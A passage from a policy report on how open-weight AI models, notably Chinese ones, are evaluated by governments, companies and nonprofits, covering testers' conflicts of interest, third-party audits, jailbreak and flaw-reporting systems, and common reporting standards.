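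Testing the largest open-weight models requires expensive computers, even though the weights are free. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In each one, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. For the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, but no document records it running a model. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access had partial independence at most.

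Nobody can reliably trace a flawed model once it has spread. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party pointed out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A company could read about a flaw in GLM-5.3 without knowing that one of its suppliers uses the model.

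### The interests of outside testers

The US government has told CAISI to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, but CAISI also publishes results in their favour. For example, it found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Even so, a reader who sees only CAISI's reports will learn far more about the weaknesses of Chinese open-weight models than about those of American ones.

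Politicians and campaigners then use the findings selectively. In an August article, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models. It says they show serious security flaws and "deep ideological alignment" with the Communist Party, and argues that the US should "go on offense" against Chinese developers. That summary is too broad, because CAISI's report on V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, and its report on GLM-5.2 has no censorship test.

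The House report uses CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. It also cites tests by an American AI developer that competes with Z.AI. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists classified briefings, which outsiders can't check, among the lawmakers' other sources. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

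Private testers have interests too. Security companies such as Gray Swan and Irregular sell testing or protection, so alarming results can help their sales. Reflection and Anthropic tested models that compete with their own. Nonprofits have less to sell, but they test for the risks they care about, which for FAR.AI and SaferAI are mainly severe ones. Academic researchers are more likely to attract attention by reporting a dramatic failure than by reporting that a model behaved well.

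Many outside tests are also small, including CAISI's ten exploit tasks and the terrorism pilot's roughly 92 responses per model. A developer that gets a bad result can reasonably ask for a larger sample. With open weights, it can also repeat the test, provided the evaluator publishes the prompts and settings.

### Third-party audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues want the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest soon for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

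The proposal covers models up to a year behind the best, which would include Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. For open-weight models, the main benefit would be that auditors could see the training data and the company's internal results before release. The common objection that auditors might leak the weights is much weaker when the company plans to publish them anyway.

Other objections are harder to answer. Auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them, and an audit can become a formality. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, finding other ways to pay auditors and creating a body to supervise them. There are also too few qualified auditors. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already test models, such as METR and SaferAI, and could gain from demand for audits. An audit of one set of weights wouldn't cover fine-tuned copies. It also seems unlikely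 that Moonshot would give its training data to American auditors, or that OpenAI would give its data to Chinese ones.

### Reporting flaws

People who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child abuse material, which could be illegal to submit.

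Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases, which is particularly useful when a jailbreak works on many models. The form has six required fields, a compromise between reporters, who want to finish quickly, and recipients, who want details. The developers they consulted included OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, but no Chinese company, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek or Moonshot would act on the reports.

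Publishing a working jailbreak for an open-weight model gives attackers a tool that will keep working on downloaded copies, but keeping it secret leaves the people who run those copies unprotected. A sensible compromise would be to warn the developer and the largest hosting companies first, since hosts can add a filter within days, and publish the details later.

### Common reporting standards

Common standards would make it easier to see why two results differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against the STREAM standard and found large differences between companies. Each company could improve its reports by adopting practices that others already use. The paper also recommends that developers say in advance what kind of evidence would indicate a substantial increase in risk. METR made a similar request of OpenAI.

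Developers can reasonably object that sample questions about weapons may themselves be hazardous. STREAM also covers only chemical and biological tests, so it doesn't address fraud or self-harm. Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could burden small developers most, and that drawing attention to gaps may lead companies to comply only superficially. A developer could also complete a standard form in full after running a poor test.

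Most of these problems would be avoided if testers were required to report five details with each score: the exact model version, whether filters were on, the number of attempts allowed per prompt, the judge model that graded the answers, and the number of prompts in each harm category. Testers already have this information, and none of it would help someone build a weapon.
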